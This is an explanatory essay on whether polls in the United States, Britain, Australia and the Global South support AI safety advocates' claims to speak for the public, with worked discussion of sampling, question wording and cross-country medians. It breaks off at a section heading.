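# Public opinion on AI risk across countries, and whether AI safety advocates represent it

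## What safety advocates claim about the public, and how a poll can test it

Public opinion on AI risk is what people outside the AI industry and government think about the harms AI might do and what should be done to prevent them. Pollsters, academics and campaign groups measure it with surveys. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of 189 such surveys from 2014 to 2023. The number of new surveys rose steadily over those years, and the great majority were of adults in the United States.

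Safety advocates are people and groups who campaign for limits on advanced AI because it might escape human control or cause a catastrophe. The outcomes they fear most are extinction, meaning the death of all or nearly all humans, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down AI systems. Safety advocates often cite these surveys, and many say the public agrees with them.

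The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report on an American poll, claims in its title that a majority supports AI safety. The British campaign group ControlAI wrote in its *2025 Poll Results* that citizens "overwhelmingly favor" halting the quick development of superintelligence, which is AI that would outperform humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) concludes that there is "a clear mandate" for caution. Each group was involved in the poll it cites. In *Poll*, an earlier release, the AI Policy Institute describes its main purpose as showing that ordinary people's worries about where AI is heading are well founded. A group with that mission can still run an honest survey, but it chooses which questions to ask.

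### The statements of 2023 and 2025

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

The experts behind the sentence were warning the public rather than speaking for it, and the sentence contains no claim about what the public thinks. Its preamble said the aim was to "open up discussion", as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", according to Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

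The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further, claiming that the statement "affirms growing public sentiment" because 61% of Americans in a recent poll believed that AI threatens humanity's future. The figure matches a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month, in which 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure (The Hill, *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future*). One poll cannot show that a sentiment is growing, and the respondents did not rank AI against other risks such as nuclear war.

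The later statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, gives public opinion a much bigger role. The institute, a think tank that has worked on large-scale technological risks since 2014, launched the statement on 22 October 2025. The statement's signatories ranged from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the project has "strong public buy-in".

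This gives the public a veto, because the prohibition would stay until people agreed to lift it, even if every scientist in the field were satisfied. The text does not specify what counts as "strong", which public counts, or who would ask them. A country whose people were already keen on superintelligence would have met one of the two conditions, which the signatories may not have had in mind.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute has since reported 71,390. These totals are evidence of organisation and reach, but they can't replace a survey, because signatories select themselves and nobody records the people who read the text and declined to sign.

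The institute cited a poll as evidence of what everyone else thought. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the launch press release (which the institute's website now dates later), quoted the institute's president, Max Tegmark: "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The number comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults in which only 5% wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". The 95% is all the other respondents, including 16% whose position the pollster classed as ambiguous, about 11% content to let companies develop the technology through normal business processes, and a few who were unsure.

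None of those people asked for a race, so Tegmark's sentence is defensible as worded. But the share relevant to the statement's demand is 64%, which combines two groups. Transformer reported in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* that 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% would accept it once developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. The statement's wording fits the second group's view rather well, but the first group wants something stricter.

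### Worry, ranking and remedies

"The public is on our side" can mean that people share the advocates' worry, rank the danger as high as the advocates do, or want the same remedies. The advocates' representativeness is how far their concerns, priorities and remedies match those of the publics they say they speak for. Campaigners and journalists often conflate the three claims, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

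Many people endorsed the global priority in the 2023 sentence while worrying little about AI in their daily lives. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put the sentence's exact words to 2,407 US adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, within days of its release. It estimated that 59% of the population agreed with the sentence and 26% disagreed. It also estimated that 68% worried about AI's negative effects "only a little bit" or less in their daily lives.

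Whether people rank AI risk above other problems is a separate question. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations that people in a new sample gave for disagreeing. The most common theme, in 36% of them, was that other problems matter more, and climate change came up particularly often. Another 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Some of these people were still uneasy about AI, which a poll that recorded only "disagree" would not show. One thought extinction far-fetched but wanted people to use and monitor the technology carefully.

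*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper in favour of mobilising the public on AI, argues that talking to people directly about existential risk will not be effective in building a mass movement. If that is right, agreeing with the advocates' gravest warning takes fairly little commitment, and it is weak evidence of what people would march or vote for.

Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who agree with the sentence may not support particular policies, and that people who reject the comparison with nuclear war may still back concrete measures. It can also be unclear what remedy a statement proposes. According to Hardin, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the 2025 statement, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On that reading, a voter who wants safety tests and a voter who wants development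 stopped altogether could both count as supporters, even though they would agree on little about what a government should do next year.

Each of these claims may also be about one country, the West or the world. The Center for AI Safety cited a figure for Americans to support a call for a global priority. In the 2025 release Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, complained that AI developers had never asked "humanity" for its consent and said "We did", while Hardin wrote of "a growing global consensus". The poll behind both statements covered only the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. The difference matters because Dreksler and colleagues found that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain, and they warned against applying Western findings to other places.

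### How to read a poll result

Whether a survey can support any of these claims depends first on who answered it. In a probability sample, every adult has a known chance of selection. If a pollster draws 1,000 names at random from a register of 20 million adults, each adult's chance is one in 20,000, and nobody can volunteer. Pollsters usually interview these samples by phone or in person, though some recruit people at random and then question them online.

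An online panel is a pool of internet users who have signed up to answer surveys. Rethink Priorities used one called Prolific and paid respondents £0.60 for a survey that took about four minutes.

Pollsters correct a lopsided panel by weighting. If young men make up 10% of the respondents and 15% of the population, each young man's answer counts one and a half times. This corrects the balance of age and sex, but it can't add people who never go online, and it doesn't help if the young men who join panels think differently from those who don't. About 7% of US adults did not use the internet in 2021, so missing them is a small problem there, but the problem is very large in countries where half the adults are offline.

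Probability samples cost more, and they are rare in this field. Among the AI surveys whose method Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used one, while 43% recruited people online and made no adjustment. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports that finding from a test in which 29,937 US adults, from three opt-in and three probability-based panels, answered the same questionnaire.

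The margin of error measures only the error due to chance in who is sampled. For a random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, it is about 98/√*n* percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,000 respondents it is 3.1 points, so a reported 52% is compatible with a true figure from 49% to 55%. With 200 respondents, a typical size for a single age group, it is nearly 7 points.

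Two of the advocates' polls show that pollsters use "margin of error" differently. Bryson Gillette reported ±2.2 points for 2,000 people, which is the margin for a simple random sample and makes no allowance for the firm's weighting. The AI Policy Institute reported a more cautious ±4.2 points for 1,007 people recruited through online panels. That is the margin for a random sample of about 545 people, probably because it allows for weighting. Neither figure accounts for the risk that the panel was unrepresentative or the question was flawed.

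The way a question is asked can change a result by far more than 4 points. A prompted question lists possible answers, while an unprompted one asks people to come up with their own. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from after the 2008 US presidential election, when pollsters asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list of five options, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it when there was no list.

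Salience is how readily people name an issue without help, or how high they rank it against others. Unprompted questions are one way to measure it. An issue can worry most people and still have almost no salience. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of about 28 surveys, found high concern about AI and strong support for regulating it, yet fewer than 1% of people called AI the most important political issue. That figure may well have changed in the three years since.

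The format of a question can also affect the result. Many polls read out a statement and ask whether people agree, and some people tend to agree with whatever they hear. Pew Research Center reports that this tendency is stronger among less educated and less informed respondents, and it recommends asking people to choose between alternatives instead. The 59% who agreed with the extinction sentence were answering an agree-or-disagree question, so some of them may have agreed only out of politeness.

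A forced choice makes respondents pick one option, such as being more concerned or more excited about AI. This prevents them from simply agreeing with a statement, but the result depends on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute asked American voters about banning local data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative came with safety and security requirements, 38% chose the identically worded ban, so neither figure can be treated as the true level of support.

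A choice between two sides can also hide people who hold neither view. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British government survey in which 43% thought AI's risks and benefits were about equal, 28% saw more risk, and 14% saw more benefit. Comparing only the last two figures gives two pessimists for every optimist and leaves out the largest group.

International surveys add one more trap. They often report a cross-country median, the middle value when the country results are put in order, and the median ignores population. Take five invented countries:

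| Country | Adults (millions) | Share worried about AI | Worried adults (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| B | 100 | 55% | 55 |
| C | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| D | 40 | 70% | 28 |
| E | 10 | 80% | 8 |

The median is 60%, the figure for country C, and worried people are a majority in four of the five countries. But only 35% of all adults are worried, or 421 million out of 1,200 million. A headline of "60% across five countries" would be correct, but most readers would take it to mean that most people are worried. The median describes a typical country, which is useful for guessing what governments will hear from their voters. An advocate who speaks for humanity needs the share of all adults who are worried, and nobody can calculate that without a sound survey in country A.

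## The case that polls endorse the advocates

People who hold this view argue that governments aren't doing what voters want. Large majorities want AI companies to show that their systems are safe before releasing them, and only a few per cent want development to go as fast as possible. Supporters of rival parties agree on this, and the majorities remain when pollsters change the wording or mention the drawbacks. Governments have nevertheless left most safety decisions to the companies. On this view, advocates of binding limits are asking for what voters already want, while the executives racing to build superintelligence and the politicians who let them are acting against public opinion.

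The argument is that the public shares the advocates' worries and supports their remedies. It can hold even if people rank AI below inflation or health care, because a government can act on a popular demand that few voters put first. But campaign groups produced much of the evidence for it, so the wording of their questions matters a great deal.

### The American polls

The AI Policy Institute makes the most detailed version of the case in *The AI Safety Majority*, based on a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Each central question described two policies and asked which one respondents preferred. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording. Under "no regulation", AI systems would face no requirements, and users would bear all the responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety and security measures into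 their most advanced models, including measures to stop AI from evading human control or helping people make bioweapons. The "ban" would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved they would be safe.

Voters preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The AI Policy Institute interprets that last result as more a refusal to leave AI unregulated than a call for prohibition, which seems right. On that reading, the poll fits the institute's position better than that of groups whose main demand is prohibition. Those groups can point to another item, in which 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it, which is close to the demand in the 2025 statement on superintelligence.

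The most popular item was a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, with 86% in favour and 6% against. Democrats (88%), independents (86%) and Republicans (83%) hardly differed. The question didn't specify a mechanism or mention any drawbacks, and the institute notes that researchers' versions of the idea range from controls on specialised chips to cutting a data centre's power. Few people would object in principle to being able to turn a machine off, so the 86% is better evidence that no group is inclined to oppose the idea than that voters would give something up for it.

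Democrats and Republicans disagree about most kinds of regulation, so their similar views on AI are harder to dismiss. Among Democrats, 82% preferred guardrails to no regulation, as did 77% of Republicans. Republicans were slightly more likely to support a formal safety review before release (66% to 64%). The agreement is weaker on international action, which many advocates consider essential. Among Democrats, 55% supported shared safety standards with other countries, compared with 49% of Republicans. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently, about six in ten Democrats chose coordination and about six in ten Republicans chose independence.

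Age divided voters more than party did. Among those aged 18 to 34, 74% wanted the off switch, but only 50% preferred a required government review to a voluntary one, compared with 65% of all voters.

The AI Policy Institute designed and ran the survey itself. On a fundraising page, it reported receiving about $2.3 million over twelve months, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and said it had taken its polling directly to senior policymakers in both parties. The institute focuses on the risk that humans lose control of AI, so its donors are paying for evidence on a question where it already has a position.

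The Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 adults, which the firm Bryson Gillette carried out in autumn 2025, covered remedies in more detail. The institute reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. (The 64% who would accept superhuman AI only once it is safe, or never, were answering a different question.) Respondents who knew more about what AI can already do were more likely to want strong regulation.

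Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI, which said that proponents saw "enormous benefits", that critics warned of "extreme risks", and that many researchers thought such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They then rated reasons for and against building it. Solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to build it according to 67%, and 66% called human extinction a good reason not to. The description was a fair way to brief people on an unfamiliar subject, but the survey measures the views of people who have just read a briefing.

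The pause figure is weaker than the headline suggests because respondents rated each approach separately and could support several at once. In Bryson Gillette's ranking, "regulation like software" came third overall, ahead of the pause. If at least 64% supported each of them, at least 28% must have supported both. Some of those people may want a pause first and light rules afterwards, but others probably approved of anything that sounded responsible. Among people who use AI every day, 39% supported even "unrestricted development". The finding that only 5% want development as quickly as possible is more reliable, because respondents to that question had to choose one course.

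In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a plan from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported it. If that result is sound, support for a ban can be much higher than the 21% who preferred a ban to guardrails in June. The two figures are compatible because many people will approve of a strict plan when they see it alone but choose a milder one when they see both.

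### Britain and Australia

The British evidence comes from a survey of 2,344 adults that YouGov conducted for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025. Perrigo (2025), in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, reported that 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% would outlaw the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. Three quarters supported a legal ban on AI systems that can escape their environments, and 63% supported a ban on systems that can make themselves smarter or more powerful.

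Labour promised AI legislation before the 2024 election, then repeatedly delayed it in government. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, told Perrigo that the public wanted "these promises to be met". That argument is strong for the safety law, on which ControlAI could claim the support of almost nine in ten Britons. Support was 27 points lower for an outright ban than for requiring proof of safety, which suggests that about a quarter of the public, perhaps more, would back ControlAI on proof of safety but not on a ban.

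The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports that 63% of Australians said AI was being introduced too fast, almost unchanged from 64% five months earlier. Talbot Mills Research surveyed 2,010 adults online for the campaign in late January. Minderoo, an Australian philanthropic foundation, hosts the report. The campaign emphasises jobs, privacy and criminal misuse, so its concerns are broader than those of groups that focus on loss of control.

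Of the three options in its question on rules, 53% of respondents chose a "balanced approach" with clear rules that still allowed innovation, 36% chose strict rules "even if it slows innovation", and about 5% chose minimal rules. The pollster then asked the people who had chosen balance which way they leaned. About 33 of the 53 points went to strict rules, bringing their total to 69%, and the total for minimal rules rose to 22%.

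A campaigner could quote the 69%, but an opponent could reply that most Australians chose a compromise when offered one. The campaign reports both numbers and describes balance as the most popular option. The trend is more favorable to advocates, as the share of people whose first choice was strict rules rose from 28% to 36% between August 2025 and January 2026.

### The charge of leading questions

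Critics say that campaigners create majorities by the way they word poll questions. One of the more detailed critiques is *Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. It criticizes Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck about polls that mostly concern jobs and the cost of living. Blue Rose isn't a safety group, but the criticism would apply just as well to safety groups' polls.

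Two of ITIF's points are valid. One question asked whether the government should help workers who lose their jobs to AI or give tech companies incentives to innovate, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Anyone who favoured innovation had to accept job losses, and only 20% chose that option. The deck also reports a test of an advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis. The final slide shows how much such videos raised support for Democrats.

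ITIF's other complaints are weaker when checked against the deck itself. It accused Blue Rose of presenting it as an established fact that the economy is rigged, then treating 64% agreement as confirmation. Respondents actually chose between that statement and its opposite, that America is mostly fair, and neither statement mentioned AI. ITIF also accused Blue Rose of burying a finding that 44% of Americans were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic, while leading with the 69% who thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Both findings are on the same slide, along with one ITIF left out, that 39% were pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 18% optimistic.

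This critic has interests of its own. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the donors that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. The two organizations' donors are not a reason to ignore ITIF's sound points or the AI Policy Institute's data.

Some of ITIF's objection also applies to the safety polls. The AI Policy Institute describes its central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the wording of the guardrails option doesn't match that description. It lists bioweapons and the loss of human control as dangers the rules would address, and omits expense, slower progress and competition with China.

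The same survey contains fairer questions, which give a rough idea of how much the wording matters. On eight items, respondents read the arguments of supporters and critics before saying whether they supported a policy, and 55% to 71% did. On the three items about human control, they read only a statement, and 82% to 86% agreed with it. The subjects differ, so wording may explain only part of the gap. Still, the lower range is the safer guide to what voters would support after hearing an opponent, and all eight policies had majority support. Respondents supported a bill requiring safety tests before release by 71% to 13%, after reading that it might slow innovation and give government too much control.

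A 2024 dispute in California over Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safety protocols and undergo audits, gave pollsters a rare chance to test the objection. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) showed a large majority for the bill. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), a memo from the firm Bold Decision that names no sponsor, reported the reverse. The AI Policy Institute then wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. It found 2.5 times more voters supporting the bill than opposing it (AI Policy Institute, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*).

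| Question written by | Date (2024) | What respondents read first | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | July | Supporters' and opponents' arguments | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision (Rosenblatt) | August | Fines on small startups, orders from "state bureaucrats", jobs leaving California | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball | September | Both sides' arguments, in wording written jointly | 62% | 25% |

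Wording can therefore turn a clear majority into a minority, and this is as serious a problem as the critics say. But when an advocate and a sceptic wrote the question together, the result nearly matched the advocate's own poll. The outlier was the poll that gave only the case against the bill.

Later questions in the joint poll were less favourable to the bill. After reading fuller arguments, 54% agreed more with the bill's supporters and 28% with its opponents. When the question also named prominent people and organisations on each side, including Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, the split was 48% to 33%. A real campaign would look more like that last question, so advocates would probably lose some of their majority during one. The bill also did not propose a ban on superintelligence, so the poll can't show how such a ban would fare if tested the same way.

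University of Maryland researchers used a similar method on a wider set of proposals for the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). They briefed 1,202 adults and gave them arguments for and against each proposal, after experts from both sides had checked the material. Of these adults, 79% supported a government-run test before release, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. In the version described in Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*, majorities found four of the five arguments against such tests convincing, but most respondents still wanted the tests. The tests were for AI that makes decisions in areas such as banking, housing and health care, so the result is better evidence that the public supports the advocates' preferred method than that it shares their fears about superintelligence.

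### What pollsters with no campaign find

Advocates also answer the charge of bias by saying that news organisations and universities get similar results. The evidence supports this well for worry about AI and for the pace of its development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago. The center interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel in late September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government.

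The AP-NORC (2026) partners funded the center's July 2026 poll themselves, according to a notice on it, and they probably funded the September poll too. Neither organisation campaigns on AI.

Other pollsters found a similar figure for pace. About six in ten registered voters told Fox News early in 2026 that the use of AI was moving too quickly, and 6% said too slowly. In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% said too quickly and 2% too slowly. Blue Rose, whose question on pace had none of the loaded language that ITIF objected to, found 57% and 2%. The majority varies by 14 points across these polls, but at most 6% in any of them said AI was moving too slowly.

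Other polls also support the advocates' figures on concern and regulation. In June 2026, the same month as the AI Policy Institute's survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned. The AI Policy Institute's figures were 56% and 18%, so its panel of internet volunteers doesn't seem to have been unusually fearful. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans held that view.

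The independent polls also contain details that campaigners tend to leave out. AP-NORC's respondents gave protecting workers as high a priority as human control, and they could call every goal important without choosing between them. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, a wider gap than the AI Policy Institute's results on safety rules would suggest. Most Americans want more regulation, but 63% of the voters in the Fox News poll lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, so advocates who win support for a new regulator may still have to persuade people to trust it.

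The agreement covers pace, concern and regulation in general. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may be thinking of a job, a child's homework or the end of humanity, and the answer is the same in each case. Many safety advocates differ from other critics of the industry in wanting pauses and bans, and the American figures on those remedies come from the Future of Life Institute, the AI Policy Institute and a progressive polling firm. These figures may be right, but news organisations and universities have confirmed much less of this part of the case.

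All of this evidence comes from three rich English-speaking countries, home to about one in twenty of the world's people. Outside the United States, it consists of two surveys, both from campaign groups. The three publics also share much of their news about AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected societies would be. Advocates have good grounds to tell legislators in Washington, London or Canberra that voters want binding safety rules. But the evidence can't support the claim of a "growing global consensus", which would require comparable answers from countries such as India, Nigeria and Brazil.

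## The case that polls undercut the advocates

Critics make two arguments against the claim that safety advocates speak for the public. The first is that people in much of the world feel more hope than fear about AI, so advocates are treating the worries of a few rich countries as everyone's. The second is that people do worry about AI, but about jobs, exclusion, surveillance and tools that fail in their own languages, which advocates treat as secondary.

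Both arguments cite the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Some writers prefer "Global Majority", because most of the world's people live there. Writers also disagree about whether to include China, which matters because it has about 1.4 billion people and its public is unusually optimistic about AI.

### More hope than fear

Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, makes the first argument. She told Abdelsattar (2025, *Fear is a privilege*) that people in Western societies are preoccupied with what they might lose, while people in the Global South still think about what they might gain. Mobile data in India, for instance, used to be very expensive and is now among the cheapest in the world. Millions of young Indians have therefore seen technology improve their lives, and they expect the same from AI. The Rockefeller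 Foundation's *Flipping the Narrative*, a profile of Arora, describes the evidence as "survey after survey" reporting optimism.

The argument became more prominent in September 2026, when leaders of top AI companies published warnings about extinction. The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026) contrasted Western fear of AI with developing countries' hope that it will let them skip whole stages of technology. James Manyika, a Google executive, said the Global South was more optimistic about AI than the United States (Capelouto, 2026, *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says*). Google has an interest in that message, and Arora has advised the company, but neither fact makes the surveys wrong.

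Set out in steps, the argument has three premises:

1. Most people in the Global South feel more hope than fear about AI. This is a claim about opinion, and a survey could check it.
2. People who are hopeful about AI do not share the advocates' fear of extinction or loss of control, and do not want a slowdown. This is also a claim about opinion, but a question about hope in general does not test it.
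3. AI does more good than harm where teachers, doctors and honest officials are scarce. This is a claim about actual benefits and harms, which no opinion poll can settle.

The conclusion is that advocates who claim to speak for humanity are treating a Western worry as universal. The two premises about opinion would support this on their own. The premise about benefits answers the suspicion that hopeful people haven't understood the dangers. In D+C's *Why the Global South can't afford tech pessimism*, Arora describes children whose parents can neither help with homework nor pay for a tutor, and Afghan women who learn from chatbots because the Taliban have shut them out of education. Arora says these tools make mistakes but are better than no support.

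### Hope about which AI?

The advocates can best reply by disputing the second premise, because people who are optimistic about today's products may not be optimistic about superintelligence. In a 2026 survey of 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten African and South Asian countries, nearly 80% expected AI to improve education and learning, according to Stuff, a South African technology site. A student who welcomes a free tutor has not said whether companies should build superintelligence, and may never have thought about it. The 2025 statement on superintelligence would not restrict that tutor, so the benefits Arora describes are not a direct objection to the statement. They are a better objection to a pause on all new models, which could delay improvements that poorer users need.

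This reply shows only that hopeful publics might agree with the advocates, and it also applies to the West. If a Kenyan's hopes for a chatbot are little evidence of their views on superintelligence, the same is true of an American's worries about a chatbot. An advocate who uses the reply should stop citing general measures of worry, such as Pew's question about concern and excitement, and rely on the fewer polls that cover superintelligence directly.

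*The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026), a blog post, quotes a New York Times article on a KPMG survey in which 69% of people in China and 35% of Americans said AI's benefits outweighed its risks. The blogger finds this unsurprising because, in their view, AI doom is "a projective fantasy". But public hope or fear is no evidence of whether a technology is safe. The Times article suggested that the gap may reflect how each country has deployed AI and how its government and industry leaders talk about it. *WEIRD?* (Howell, 2025) considers another explanation for a similar pattern across 31 countries, that people in non-Western countries may perceive machines and algorithms differently.

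Some researchers accept that people in the Global South are hopeful about AI but see that hope as part of the danger. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) cites studies finding that people in countries such as Brazil and India trust AI more than people in richer countries do. In Brazil, trust in AI was far higher than understanding of it. The paper treats this trust as a vulnerability because an AI system, or whoever controls it, can more easily manipulate people who trust it.

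That may be right, and it challenges the premise that AI does more good than harm. But it doesn't help an advocate who claims to represent these people, because it implies that they should be worried and are not. It also invites the charge of paternalism. Arora criticizes the assumption that people in the Global South lack knowledge or capacity, and a Western campaigner who attributed their optimism to ignorance would be making that assumption. The charge is harder to make against Cecil Abungu, a lead author of the paper and coordinator of the ILINA Program, which trains AI safety researchers in Africa.

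Arora acknowledges that hopeful people also have things to fear. She told Abdelsattar that deepfake pornography and online misogyny keep many women off the internet, and she called their reluctance a rational response to an unsafe environment. The second argument starts from harms like these.

### Other worries first

Liz Orembo works at the policy research organisation Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how institutions use a system and on whom. Orembo's examples include credit scoring that quietly excludes informal workers, a digital identity programme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse,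 and a welfare system with no route of appeal.

A model can pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still do harm in a country where nobody tested it. Orembo cites a United Nations scientific panel's finding that machines had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Safety rules that work in one country can also fail in another. A transparency report, for example, is much less useful where courts, regulators and journalists can't act on what it reveals. Orembo calls the fears about the most powerful models "legitimate concerns" but argues that safety institutes measure those dangers and overlook the others.

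The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published a series of commentaries in 2025 that made a similar charge. In the introduction, *A new writing series*, Okolo (2025) argues that a Western-centred safety debate often puts "abstract future scenarios" ahead of harms to marginalised communities. Okolo also objects to the tests developers have used to show what their models can do, such as the American bar exam, and would add others, including the West African school certificate and the Thai medical licensing exam.

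In the panel transcript *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (Brookings, 2025), the speakers gave very different accounts of what safety should mean. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, speaking for Oceania, called the AI safety movement "a form of technological theology" that ignored present harms. Craig Ramlal listed the Caribbean's problems, including missing data on Creole languages, threats to call-centre and tourism jobs, and power cuts. Maia Levy Daniel said "AI safety" had no perfect Spanish translation, which could also be a problem for Latin American surveys that use the phrase.

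Other critics question whether risks can be ranked neutrally. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, a response to the September warnings, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that what experts present as objective risk reflects choices about what to name and measure. The AI Now Institute published an argument that vulnerability and exposure help determine which threats are existential, so AI could pose such a risk to some societies even without superintelligence. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, add that judgments about the "worst case" are culturally relative. That is plausible for judgments about which danger deserves money first, but much less so for whether an AI system could kill everyone, because the answer to that question doesn't depend on who asks it.

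Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people close to the movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a march in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. It also cites a survey of 17 prominent safety experts, whose main complaints about their own field included "being too insular". Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded a programme for people who make videos and posts about AI safety, doubted that a movement without "brown people" could find solutions that benefit him.

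The premises of this argument are more varied:

1. When people worry about AI, they put jobs, surveillance and exclusion ahead of extinction. This is a claim about opinion, and a survey could check it.
2. AI already causes these harms, and they are worst where institutions are weak. This is a claim about actual harm, and the evidence would be refused loans and mistranslated prescriptions.
3. The safety agenda puts catastrophic risks first. This is a claim about what safety organisations do, and their tests, budgets and demands would show whether it is true.
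4. Attention to catastrophic risks leaves less for present harms. This is a claim about a trade-off. An experiment can test it for public attention, but not for budgets or laws.

The claims about what people worry about and what the agenda puts first are enough to support the conclusion that the agenda's priorities are not the public's. The claims about harm and the trade-off support the further charge that this mismatch is unjust as well as unpopular.

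Orembo and Okolo give evidence of harm and of what the agenda covers, but neither cites a survey of what Africans or Latin Americans worry about. Most of the evidence about opinion comes from people who want the movement to grow. Transformer cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which existential risk came last among AI concerns in every demographic group. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk had the least.

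Surveys from the Global South don't always fit this argument either. TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa* reports that 58% of people in the Global South expected AI to create more jobs than it destroys, compared with 35% in the Global North. That result supports Arora and counts against the claim that fear for jobs dominates there. It does not refute Orembo, because a poll could miss a real harm. A street trader who is refused a loan because of a hidden credit score, for example, may never learn that AI was involved.

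### Can people worry about both?

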